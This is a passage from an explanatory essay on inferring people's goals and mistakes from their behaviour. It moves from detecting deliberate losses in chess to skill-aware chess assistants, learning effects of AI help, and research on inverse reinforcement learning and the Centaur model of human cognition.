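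The rarity of deliberate losses also matters. If 1 player in 10,000 throws games, even evidence that is 100 times as likely in a deliberate loss as in an honest one raises the probability of a deliberate loss to only about 1%. The true rate is hard to find. *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports that Chess.com closed the accounts of 0.52% of its active users for cheating in January 2026, but it doesn't say how many of them had lost on purpose.

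FIDE uses similar reasoning to set its thresholds for assumed cheating. In online chess, a player's moves must differ from what their rating predicts by an amount that an honest player would reach about once in 100,000 times. FIDE puts the resulting odds of cheating at only about 1,000 to 1, because it accounts for how few online players cheat. For in-person games, where it assumes cheating is rarer, the threshold is about once in 3.5 million. In both cases, a much smaller difference is enough if there is other evidence of cheating.

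Evidence accumulates over several games. Suppose a player makes one suspicious move per game, each game has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, and the games are independent. Five games multiply the odds of deliberate losing by about 400, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to only 4%. Ten games multiply the odds by about 170,000 and raise the probability to 94%. The observer must include every game in the period, because leaving out those with no suspicious moves would make an honest player look guilty.

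A careful player can avoid most of this by waiting for a position in which 30% of their peers go wrong and then making the same mistake. This is nearly impossible to detect in one game, but over many games the player would make such mistakes too often. An honest player would go wrong in all of ten such positions only about 6 times in a million. Someone who threw just one game a year, making a natural mistake after thinking for a believable amount of time, would still leave almost no evidence in the moves.

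### Why the setting matters

The player's situation can affect the probability of a deliberate loss more than the move does. A likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 raised that probability to only 1% when the prior was 1 in 10,000. But suppose the player needs to lose a few rating points to enter next week's event, and the observer thinks 1 in 20 people in that position would lose on purpose. The same ratio then raises the probability to 84%.

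The player's results in other games also help tell the two apart. Someone who loses ten games, wins a tournament for weaker players and then starts losing again gives more reason for suspicion than someone who plays badly for a month. Tiredness might explain the losses, but not why the player recovered whenever there was a prize.

Even when the setting suggests a motive, the observer has to work out what the player believed. Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem about planners and rewards, gives an example from poker. Alice holds four tens, and Bob can beat her only with two particular cards that give him a straight flush. He has raised the bet confidently. Alice can call, which means matching the bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him win.

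Alice may want to win the money. But she may also be attracted to Bob and want to lose to him, hoping that a win will put him in a good mood. Her choice depends on both her goal and what she believes about his cards:

| Alice's goal | She thinks her hand is better | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Call | Fold |
| To let Bob win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, we can rule out two of the four combinations of belief and goal, but she could still have either goal. An observer who considers both beliefs equally likely, whatever her goal, learns nothing about her goal from her choice. An observer who is 90% sure that Alice thinks she has the better hand should consider her nine times as likely to fold if she wants Bob to win as if she wants to win herself.

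Asking Alice may not help, because admitting that she let Bob win would spoil the effect. Her earlier play may not help either, because she might have tried hard to win the previous hands so that Bob would feel he was beating a serious opponent and enjoy it more.

In chess, too, the observer can't see what the player believes. Someone who gives up a rook may think the sacrifice wins, or may know that it loses and want to lose. The player's strength, the time they had and the difficulty of the position help the observer judge which is more likely.

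A single losing move by a strong player is usually weak evidence that the player wanted to lose, but a pattern of unlikely losses by someone with a reason to lose can be strong evidence. The case against Li Haoyu would have been much stronger if, after his 13 losses, he had entered a tournament for players rated below 2000 and won it.

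## Does a model of a player's mistakes make a better helper?

An observer who knows that a player wants to win and what mistakes that player tends to make could use this knowledge to help. A program with a record of someone's games can suggest three kinds of move: the one the player would probably have played anyway, mistakes included (*imitation*); the engine's top choice (*best-move advice*); or the one most likely to lead to a win for this particular player (*fitted advice*).

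Imitating a player requires only the player's policy. Recommending the best move requires only the goal, because an engine judges each move as if both sides will play well afterwards. Fitting advice to the player requires both the goal and a model of the player's limits, because the program has to predict how the player will continue after taking the advice.

### When the best move is bad advice

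Suppose a player can choose between two moves. Move A wins with perfect play, but only if the player then finds three difficult moves in a row. Move B is slightly worse by engine standards but leads to a simpler position. A club player who finds each difficult move 82% of the time wins 55% of games after A (0.82³), but 70% after B. A master finds each difficult move 97% of the time:

| Player | Wins after move A | Wins after move B | Best-move advice | Fitted advice |
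|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club player | 55% | 70% | A | B |
| Master | 91% | 80% | A | A |

The engine's choice, A, suits the master, but the club player would win 15 percentage points less often with it than with B. It may be worse than no advice. A club player who chose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time without advice would win 61% of the games (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.70). A helper that imitated these proportions would also score 61%, so it wouldn't help.

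The advice also depends on the player's goal. If the father who tried to let his daughter win played at this club level, a helper that knew this was his goal would recommend A, because A gives him the better chance of losing.

### When to step in, and with which move

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Saumik Narayanan and colleagues turn this idea into a formal problem. An assistant watches a game and may replace some of the player's moves with its own, up to a limit on the average share replaced. It chooses when to intervene and which move to play to maximize the player's expected score.

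If the assistant can intervene only once, the player will make every later move alone. The gain from playing move a in position s is then

gain(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the player's expected score without help, and Q(s, a) is the expected score if the assistant plays a and the player carries on from there. In the club player's case, V is 0.61, while Q is 0.55 for move A and 0.70 for move B. Recommending A therefore loses 0.06 and recommending B gains 0.09.

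Over a whole game, the assistant should intervene where the gain is largest. But later positions aren't known in advance, so it has to weigh a gain now against the chance of a larger one later. Narayanan and colleagues describe this timing problem but don't test a solution.

The calculation becomes circular when the assistant can intervene several times, because the value of a move then depends on how often the assistant will step in later. The researchers still use the formula for a single intervention as an approximation, which should work best when interventions are rare.

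They estimated Q and V with a network trained on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games. The network predicts both the move and the result for players at any rating from 400 to 2800. Their method, *Valuemax*, recommends the move that leads to the best predicted result for players of the same rating.

The first tests used simulated players. The researchers took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings and had the network play both sides to the end of the game, 64 times for each recommended move. Valuemax's move did better than Stockfish's at every rating, by more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 for those rated 2400. These gains are small partly because one move in a random position seldom decides a game.

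In another simulation, the assistant could intervene throughout a game. For players rated 800, Valuemax did better than Stockfish even when the assistant chose half of the moves. For players rated 2400, Valuemax did better only when the assistant chose up to about 5% of the moves. An assistant that intervenes often can find the difficult moves itself, so Stockfish's choice becomes good advice even for a weak player.

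Valuemax also intervened in different positions depending on the player's skill. At a rating of 800, positions with a weak enemy king were 19 percentage points more common among the interventions than elsewhere, compared with only 5 points at 2000. The researchers suggest that weak players may need help to finish an attack that stronger players can finish alone.

These simulations favour Valuemax, because the same network recommends the moves and simulates the human player. If the network wrongly predicts that beginners handle a certain kind of endgame well, Valuemax will steer towards that endgame, and the simulated beginners may then play it well. Stockfish gets no such benefit from the network's errors.

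### A test with 20 people

The researchers therefore recruited 20 players at local chess clubs. Each played 30 blitz games, ten for each of three methods: Valuemax, Stockfish and a human baseline without expert advice. Each game began just after the recommended move, so players couldn't reject the advice. They played against the network, set to the rating level the position came from.

Detecting the small differences seen in simulation would have required tens of thousands of games with an ordinary sample of positions, so the researchers selected 100 positions where the network predicted that Valuemax would beat both alternatives by at least 20 percentage points. The results can therefore show whether the predicted advantage is real in such positions, but not how much Valuemax would help in an ordinary game.

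Valuemax did significantly better than both alternatives for players rated below 2000. At the lowest ratings, it beat Stockfish by more than 35 points. Between 2000 and 2400, the two methods did equally well, although the network had predicted a gap of at least 20 points.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain this failure. Seven people in the top group together played about 70 games with each method. If the games are independent, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 8 points, so a true gap of 20 points would probably have shown up.

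Narayanan and colleagues note that strong players are harder to model. The choice of positions may have made this worse. At a rating of 2400, Valuemax's average advantage over Stockfish was only 0.3 points, so a position with a predicted advantage of 20 points is unusual. Some of these predictions were probably that high because the network had misjudged the position.

### Engines with weaker partners

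A program can also play alongside a weaker partner. Hamade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this in two team versions of chess. In one, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it. In the other, called *hand and brain*, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it.

An ordinary engine makes a poor partner in the coin-toss game because it plans as if it will make all of its side's moves itself. Suppose a winning plan needs four accurate moves, and the weaker partner finds each one 60% of the time. Since each partner makes about half of the moves, each move has an 80% chance of being accurate even if the engine never errs, and all four will be accurate only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An engine that names the piece in hand and brain has a similar problem. The best move may be a knight move, but "knight" is a bad choice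 if the partner will probably move the wrong knight.

The researchers built three kinds of engine that take the partner's skill into account. One includes the partner's likely moves in its tree search. Another looks a short way ahead and averages over what the partner might play. The third learns by playing the team game. The weaker partners were Maia networks, not people.

The skill-aware engines did better as partners in these team games than a conventional AlphaZero-type engine, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

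Part of this advantage may not carry over to a helper. The opposing team also has a weak player, so an engine can do better either by giving its partner easier decisions or by setting traps for the weak opponent. Hamade and colleagues examined both effects. Only the first amounts to helping the partner, and an adviser whose user faces a strong opponent would gain little from the second.

The engines also failed with an unfamiliar kind of partner. They may fail with people too, since a person may differ from Maia in ways that nobody has measured. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which studied teams made up of Maia and the engine Leela, raised a related concern that a strong teammate may lead Maia into positions unlike those in its training games. In those positions, Maia kept most of the human habits the researchers looked for, such as favoring captures, checks and castling, but it did not avoid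 moving pieces backwards any more than Leela did.

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) used hand and brain with human players rated from 400 to 2200. They all had the same partner, a Maia network playing at 1500, because the study was about when people switch roles with a program. Comparing this partner with one fitted to each player would test Hamade and colleagues' result on people.

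### Advice that players can reject

Real players can ignore advice, which makes suggesting the engine's best move even riskier. Dieckow and Murena (2026) give a small example in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A user can take a safe option worth 0.5 or continue to a second choice, where the right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth −1. Without help, the user takes the safe option, and if they do reach the second choice unaided, they guess.

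An assistant that always suggests the optimal action tells the user to continue and then to choose the right answer. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability α (alpha), the expected reward is

(1 − α) ÷ 2 + α²

A user who always accepts the suggestions earns 1, but one who accepts a quarter of them earns about 0.44, less than the 0.5 they would earn alone. This is because they sometimes follow the advice into the risky position and then reject the advice they need there. The optimal suggestions help only if the user accepts more than half of them. Below that level, the assistant should suggest the safe option.

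Dieckow and Murena also built an assistant that estimates, from the user's responses, how often they accept advice and what they do when they reject it. In a small grid world, it helped simulated users who accepted at most 30% of the advice much more than optimal suggestions did. Assistants in these tests did worst when they greatly overestimated how often the user would accept advice. A chess helper should therefore model the player's trust in it as well as their skill.

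### Winning now or learning to win

A helper that steers a player towards easy positions may also keep them weak. Suppose the club player practises move A in ten games and learns to find each of the three difficult moves 90% of the time. They will then win 73% of games after A (0.9³), more than the 70% they win after B. But a helper that fitted its advice to the player's mistakes would have recommended B in all ten games, so the player would have missed that practice.

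Winning 55% of ten practice games instead of 70% means about 1.5 fewer wins, and at a later gain of 3 percentage points per game it would take about 50 games to make them up. Someone who enjoys difficult positions may not mind this at all. A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in the current game leaves out both the later improvement and the enjoyment. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could hinder learning for this reason.

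Education researchers call the choice between giving help and holding it back the *assistance dilemma* (*AI Assistants Overassist*, 2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month experiment on this dilemma by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, with more than 200 students from chess clubs. All the students trained against an engine set to their level. At critical moments, the program told them there was an optimal move to find, and showed it to them afterwards if they missed it. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

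The group with only the alerts improved by 64%, and the group with the button by 30%. The difference persisted in tests some weeks later. Students with the button used it sparingly at first, but by the end they pressed it every three or four moves. They did this even though they told the researchers they knew it would hurt their learning. Many also found the training less enjoyable, and one said they wanted to think for themselves rather than use the button.

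Students with the button also completed fewer training games, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's page about the project, so some of the gap may come from less practice rather than from relying on the answers. The experiment also didn't compare fitted advice with best-move advice, because the button always revealed the engine's choice. But the alerts worked in almost the opposite way to Valuemax. They drew students' attention to difficult decisions and left them to find the move.

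What players review after a game seems to matter too. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform. A program's feedback on a failure improved later play, while its feedback on a success made later play worse. Yet people were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. A helper that chose which games to review could correct this habit.

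Computers can help people learn chess. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The computers served as opponents, and the players still had to find their own moves. The paper also notes that contests ban computer help. A chess helper's legitimate users are therefore mostly training or playing for fun, and many of them would give up some wins to improve or to enjoy the game more.

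## Do the lessons hold outside board games?

Researchers who study tournament chess know that the player wants to win. They can judge each move with an engine, measure the player's skill by rating, and see every position exactly in the game record. The player also makes thousands of similar decisions over the years. Researchers who study decisions elsewhere usually lack at least one of these five advantages, and often all of them.

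Without rules or a prize, a person's goal can be unclear. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017), in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, describe a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may value smoking, or he may not value it but be addicted and expect to relapse. Both theories predict that he will smoke in a wide range of circumstances, so watching him in more of them wouldn't show which is true. The difference matters for a machine designed to help him, which would have a reason to offer him cigarettes only if he values smoking.

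Many decisions also have no engine to judge them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the example of designing a city in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The effects of a city plan take decades to appear, nobody can build the alternatives for comparison, and people who disagree about what a city is for would rate the same result differently.

A chess player and an observer see the same board, but in daily life the observer often doesn't know what the person knew. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk, not coffee. Records can also omit the events that explain a person's behavior. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or internship the reading was for.

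Outside games, it is often hard to observe the same person's decisions repeatedly. Online services more often have short records of many people than long records of one person. Even a long record may show the purpose of someone's behaviour only once. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. If a theory that identifies the real goal gets two days wrong for other reasons, a researcher who chooses the more accurate theory will infer the wrong goal.

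Steinhardt and Evans argue that a theory with the right goal doesn't always predict the details better, such as which boring tasks the person chooses. For example, models that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better than models built on the trees of phrases that linguists use to describe sentences. A change of circumstances would be a better test of the two theories about the boring task. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the person would take it if they wanted the goal, but not if they enjoyed the task.

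### When the model of the person is wrong

The other advantage of chess is an independent measure of skill. Steinhardt and Evans show what can happen without one by simulating a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. The reward for finishing falls very slightly each day, so a perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never.

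They compare two observers who try to infer how much the person values finishing. One uses the Boltzmann model with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, this observer is very confident that finishing is worth less to the person than the effort it takes. When the person finishes on day nine, the observer concludes that the choices were mostly noise and returns to roughly its starting estimate.

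The other observer allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever happens soon. This observer never becomes confident that the person doesn't care about the task. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, people divide a future cost or reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose the work costs 1 and brings a reward of 2.5 the next day. On any day before the deadline, the two options look like this:

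work today: −1 + 2.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25

work tomorrow: −1 ÷ 2 + 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.33

The person therefore waits, and makes the same calculation the next day. On the last day, waiting would mean never finishing, which is worth 0, so the person does the work. For eight days the person acts like someone who doesn't want the reward, even though it is worth two and a half times the effort.

A procrastinator makes an error that depends on the situation, like the chess player who takes a pawn and later loses a rook. The procrastinator repeats the error every day until the deadline arrives. A model with a single noise level can't reproduce that pattern, so this lesson from chess applies to procrastination too.

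Observing how the person handled earlier deadlines would help only if the observer knew how much those tasks had mattered to them. Chess and Go ratings avoid this problem because they come from games that nearly everyone was trying to win.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show mathematically that a very small error in the model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. This doesn't mean that every small error will. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues inferred goals even from failed plans in their simulated mazes because they had modelled roughly the right kind of limit.

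### Would perfect prediction be enough?

Christiano imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. We then have to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. The later theorem about planners and reward functions supports his view, since it shows that such a table is compatible with any goal.

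Christiano argues that a machine that only has to match human experts can copy them, and a more accurate model makes a better copy. But a perfect copy repeats the original's mistakes, which is why the helper that imitated the club player didn't help. To do better than the player, the machine has to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard. A model of human mistakes lets it do this, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair".

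Russell also holds that machines must understand how people come to act in order to learn what people want. Christiano is more doubtful that anyone can supply this understanding. He expects that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely. Ordinary training wouldn't produce such a description, because it rewards accurate predictions of actions without identifying which actions are mistakes. He also thinks cognitive scientists may eventually conclude that the question of what a person really wants wasn't well defined.

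He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, which fits the evidence from chess. He lists driving from one place to another as one task where they can work, whereas Russell uses a drive to the airport as an example of a goal that nobody has fully specified. Both can be right, because drifting out of a lane is easy to recognise as a mistake, but driving fast might be a mistake or a preference for arriving early.

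### Asking people what they want

People can also say what they want, so a machine doesn't have to infer everything from their choices. Russell told 80,000 Hours that conversations and books, including novels, contain a lot of information about human preferences. A machine could use them to form a general prior, then refine it as it learned more about a particular person. According to the interviewer's summary of his book, a machine that is uncertain about its objective will also ask for clarification. In the café example, it could ask whether the person knew the café was closed, which might not be clear even from years of recorded walks.

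Christiano's version of the problem already allows the machine to ask questions, but the machine still has to decide how far to trust the answers. Suppose people who care about finishing a paper say so 95% of the time, and people who don't care still claim to 30% of the time. Hearing "I care about it" multiplies the odds that the person does by about three, so an observer who started with even odds would be 76% sure. Asking helps much less once the observer has become overconfident. If a wrong model of procrastination had already lowered the probability to 1 in 1,000, the same answer would raise it only to about 0.3%.

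People can also be wrong about themselves, as a smoker in denial about the health risks may be. Steinhardt and Evans discuss a proposal to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. Chess gives this some support, because players make better moves when they have more time, as we would expect if they want to win. If skilled players wanted to lose, more time should make them better at losing. The proposal still assumes that thinking brings people closer to what they want, which may not be true of someone who spends the extra time inventing excuses.

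Corrections limit the harm from a wrong guess about what a person wants, because the person can turn down the suggestion and the machine can learn from the refusal. This works well when the machine suggests a chess move or a restaurant, but less well when it suggests a city plan, because the people affected may not notice the mistake for twenty years.

### Centaur

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour fairly predictable. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took a large step in that direction with Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

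The researchers rewrote 160 experiments as text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as gambling on slot machines, memorising letters and predicting the weather from cards. The researchers left the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters to predict only the words that recorded a person's response.

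The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made, converted from the paper's logarithmic scores:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A slot-machine task with a new number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

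Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments that the researchers compared. It also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although it had not trained on logical reasoning. On those questions, it still gave the person's answer a typical probability of only about 19%.

One experiment supports the idea that people differ in how they decide as well as in how noisy their decisions are. Participants choose a spaceship, travel to a planet and look for treasure. Some repeat choices that led to treasure, others work out which spaceship is likely to reach the better planet, and some mix the two. Participants simulated by Centaur showed the same variety. But unlike chess ratings, these strategies don't form a scale of skill. Psych-101 also contains little information about individuals, such as their age or personality, and its participants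 come mostly from rich Western countries.

### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. When Centaur predicts a choice, it is given all the real choices the person has made so far, but when it simulates a person, it has to continue from its own earlier choices.

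One of their tests has two slot machines. For 50 rounds, one pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then they swap for another 50. Suppose a person always chooses the better machine, except during the five rounds it takes to notice the swap. A rule that always predicts the same choice as last time will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the rule is used to play the game, it never switches machines. Its accuracy makes this failure to learn easy to miss, just as accuracy made the wrong goal easy to miss in the 99 days of boring work.

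When Centaur played this game, its choices shifted only weakly between machines on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama behaved more like the reference learner, even though Centaur predicted that learner's choices better. However, the reference learner was a simple mathematical model of learning, not a group of people.

A comparison with human data gave a similar result. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in the same kind of task, Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. The two research groups used different measures, and similar total earnings can come from different patterns of choices. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data,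 a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them.

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. They add that "bounded rationality" is meaningful only if the model specifies the bounds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly disputes that a model's ability to reproduce human behaviour is evidence that it works the way people do.

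An imperfect model can still help researchers find better theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had language models invent theories of how people choose between two products and design experiments to compare them, with Centaur standing in for human participants. They then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' predictions of how often people would choose each product were off by roughly 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two textbook rules the process started from. Younes Strittmatter, one of the lead researchers, also co-wrote the critique by Namazova and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Centaur only had to be accurate enough to show which theory was better.

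This partly answers Christiano, since an accurate predictor helped produce a readable description of how people decide. But the description doesn't identify their mistakes. For example, a theory that people ignore small differences in product ratings doesn't show whether they overlook those differences or don't care about them.

Centaur's predictions don't identify goals either. The instructions it receives often state the goal. In one slot-machine task, the text Binz and colleagues gave it says "Your goal is to choose the slot machines" that pay the most points. Their tests cover choices, response times and brain activity, and none requires Centaur to infer an unknown goal. A suitable test would be to tell some participants to lose as many points as possible and remove the instructions from the text. A model would then have to distinguish these participants from the rest and explain the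 mistakes in both groups.

### Fitting limits to recorded decisions

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) try to specify the bounds that Orr and colleagues find missing in Centaur. They want to describe imperfect decisions in a few numbers that a person can interpret, with medicine as one intended use. They note that most earlier work on inferring rewards assumes that people act almost ideally.

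In their model, a person first turns observations into beliefs and then turns beliefs into an action, and either step can go wrong. A doctor may misread the evidence, or may read it correctly and still choose badly. In their main example, the person maximises expected reward minus three penalties, for departing from a usual way of acting, from initial assumptions about how the world works, and from a usual way of updating beliefs. The sizes of the penalties describe the person's limits. Jacob and colleagues' chess search used a similar penalty for moves that people rarely play.

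The researcher divides the model's parameters into those that set the standard for good decisions and those that describe the person, then fixes the first group and estimates the second from behaviour. If the goal is in the first group, the estimates of the person's limits depend on which goal the researcher assumed.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a doctor doesn't order a scan. If a researcher assumes that missing the disease is 20 times as bad as doing a scan, then skipping the scan is, on average, twice as bad as ordering it. The doctor seems to have made a mistake, perhaps by believing that the risk was below 5%. If the researcher assumes that missing the disease is only 5 times as bad as doing a scan, then skipping the scan is, on average, half as bad as ordering it, and the same decision looks sensible.

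In a simulation, researchers can check whether such a method recovers the limits they built into the simulated doctors. They can't do this with records of real doctors, because nobody knows those doctors' true limits or exactly how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary scan. Accurate predictions would show that the estimated numbers summarise the doctors' behaviour well, but not that the assumed goal was right. Researchers could ask the doctors beforehand how many unnecessary scans they would accept to catch one case. The answers might not be completely reliable, but they would be evidence about the goal separate from the decisions the researchers are trying to explain.
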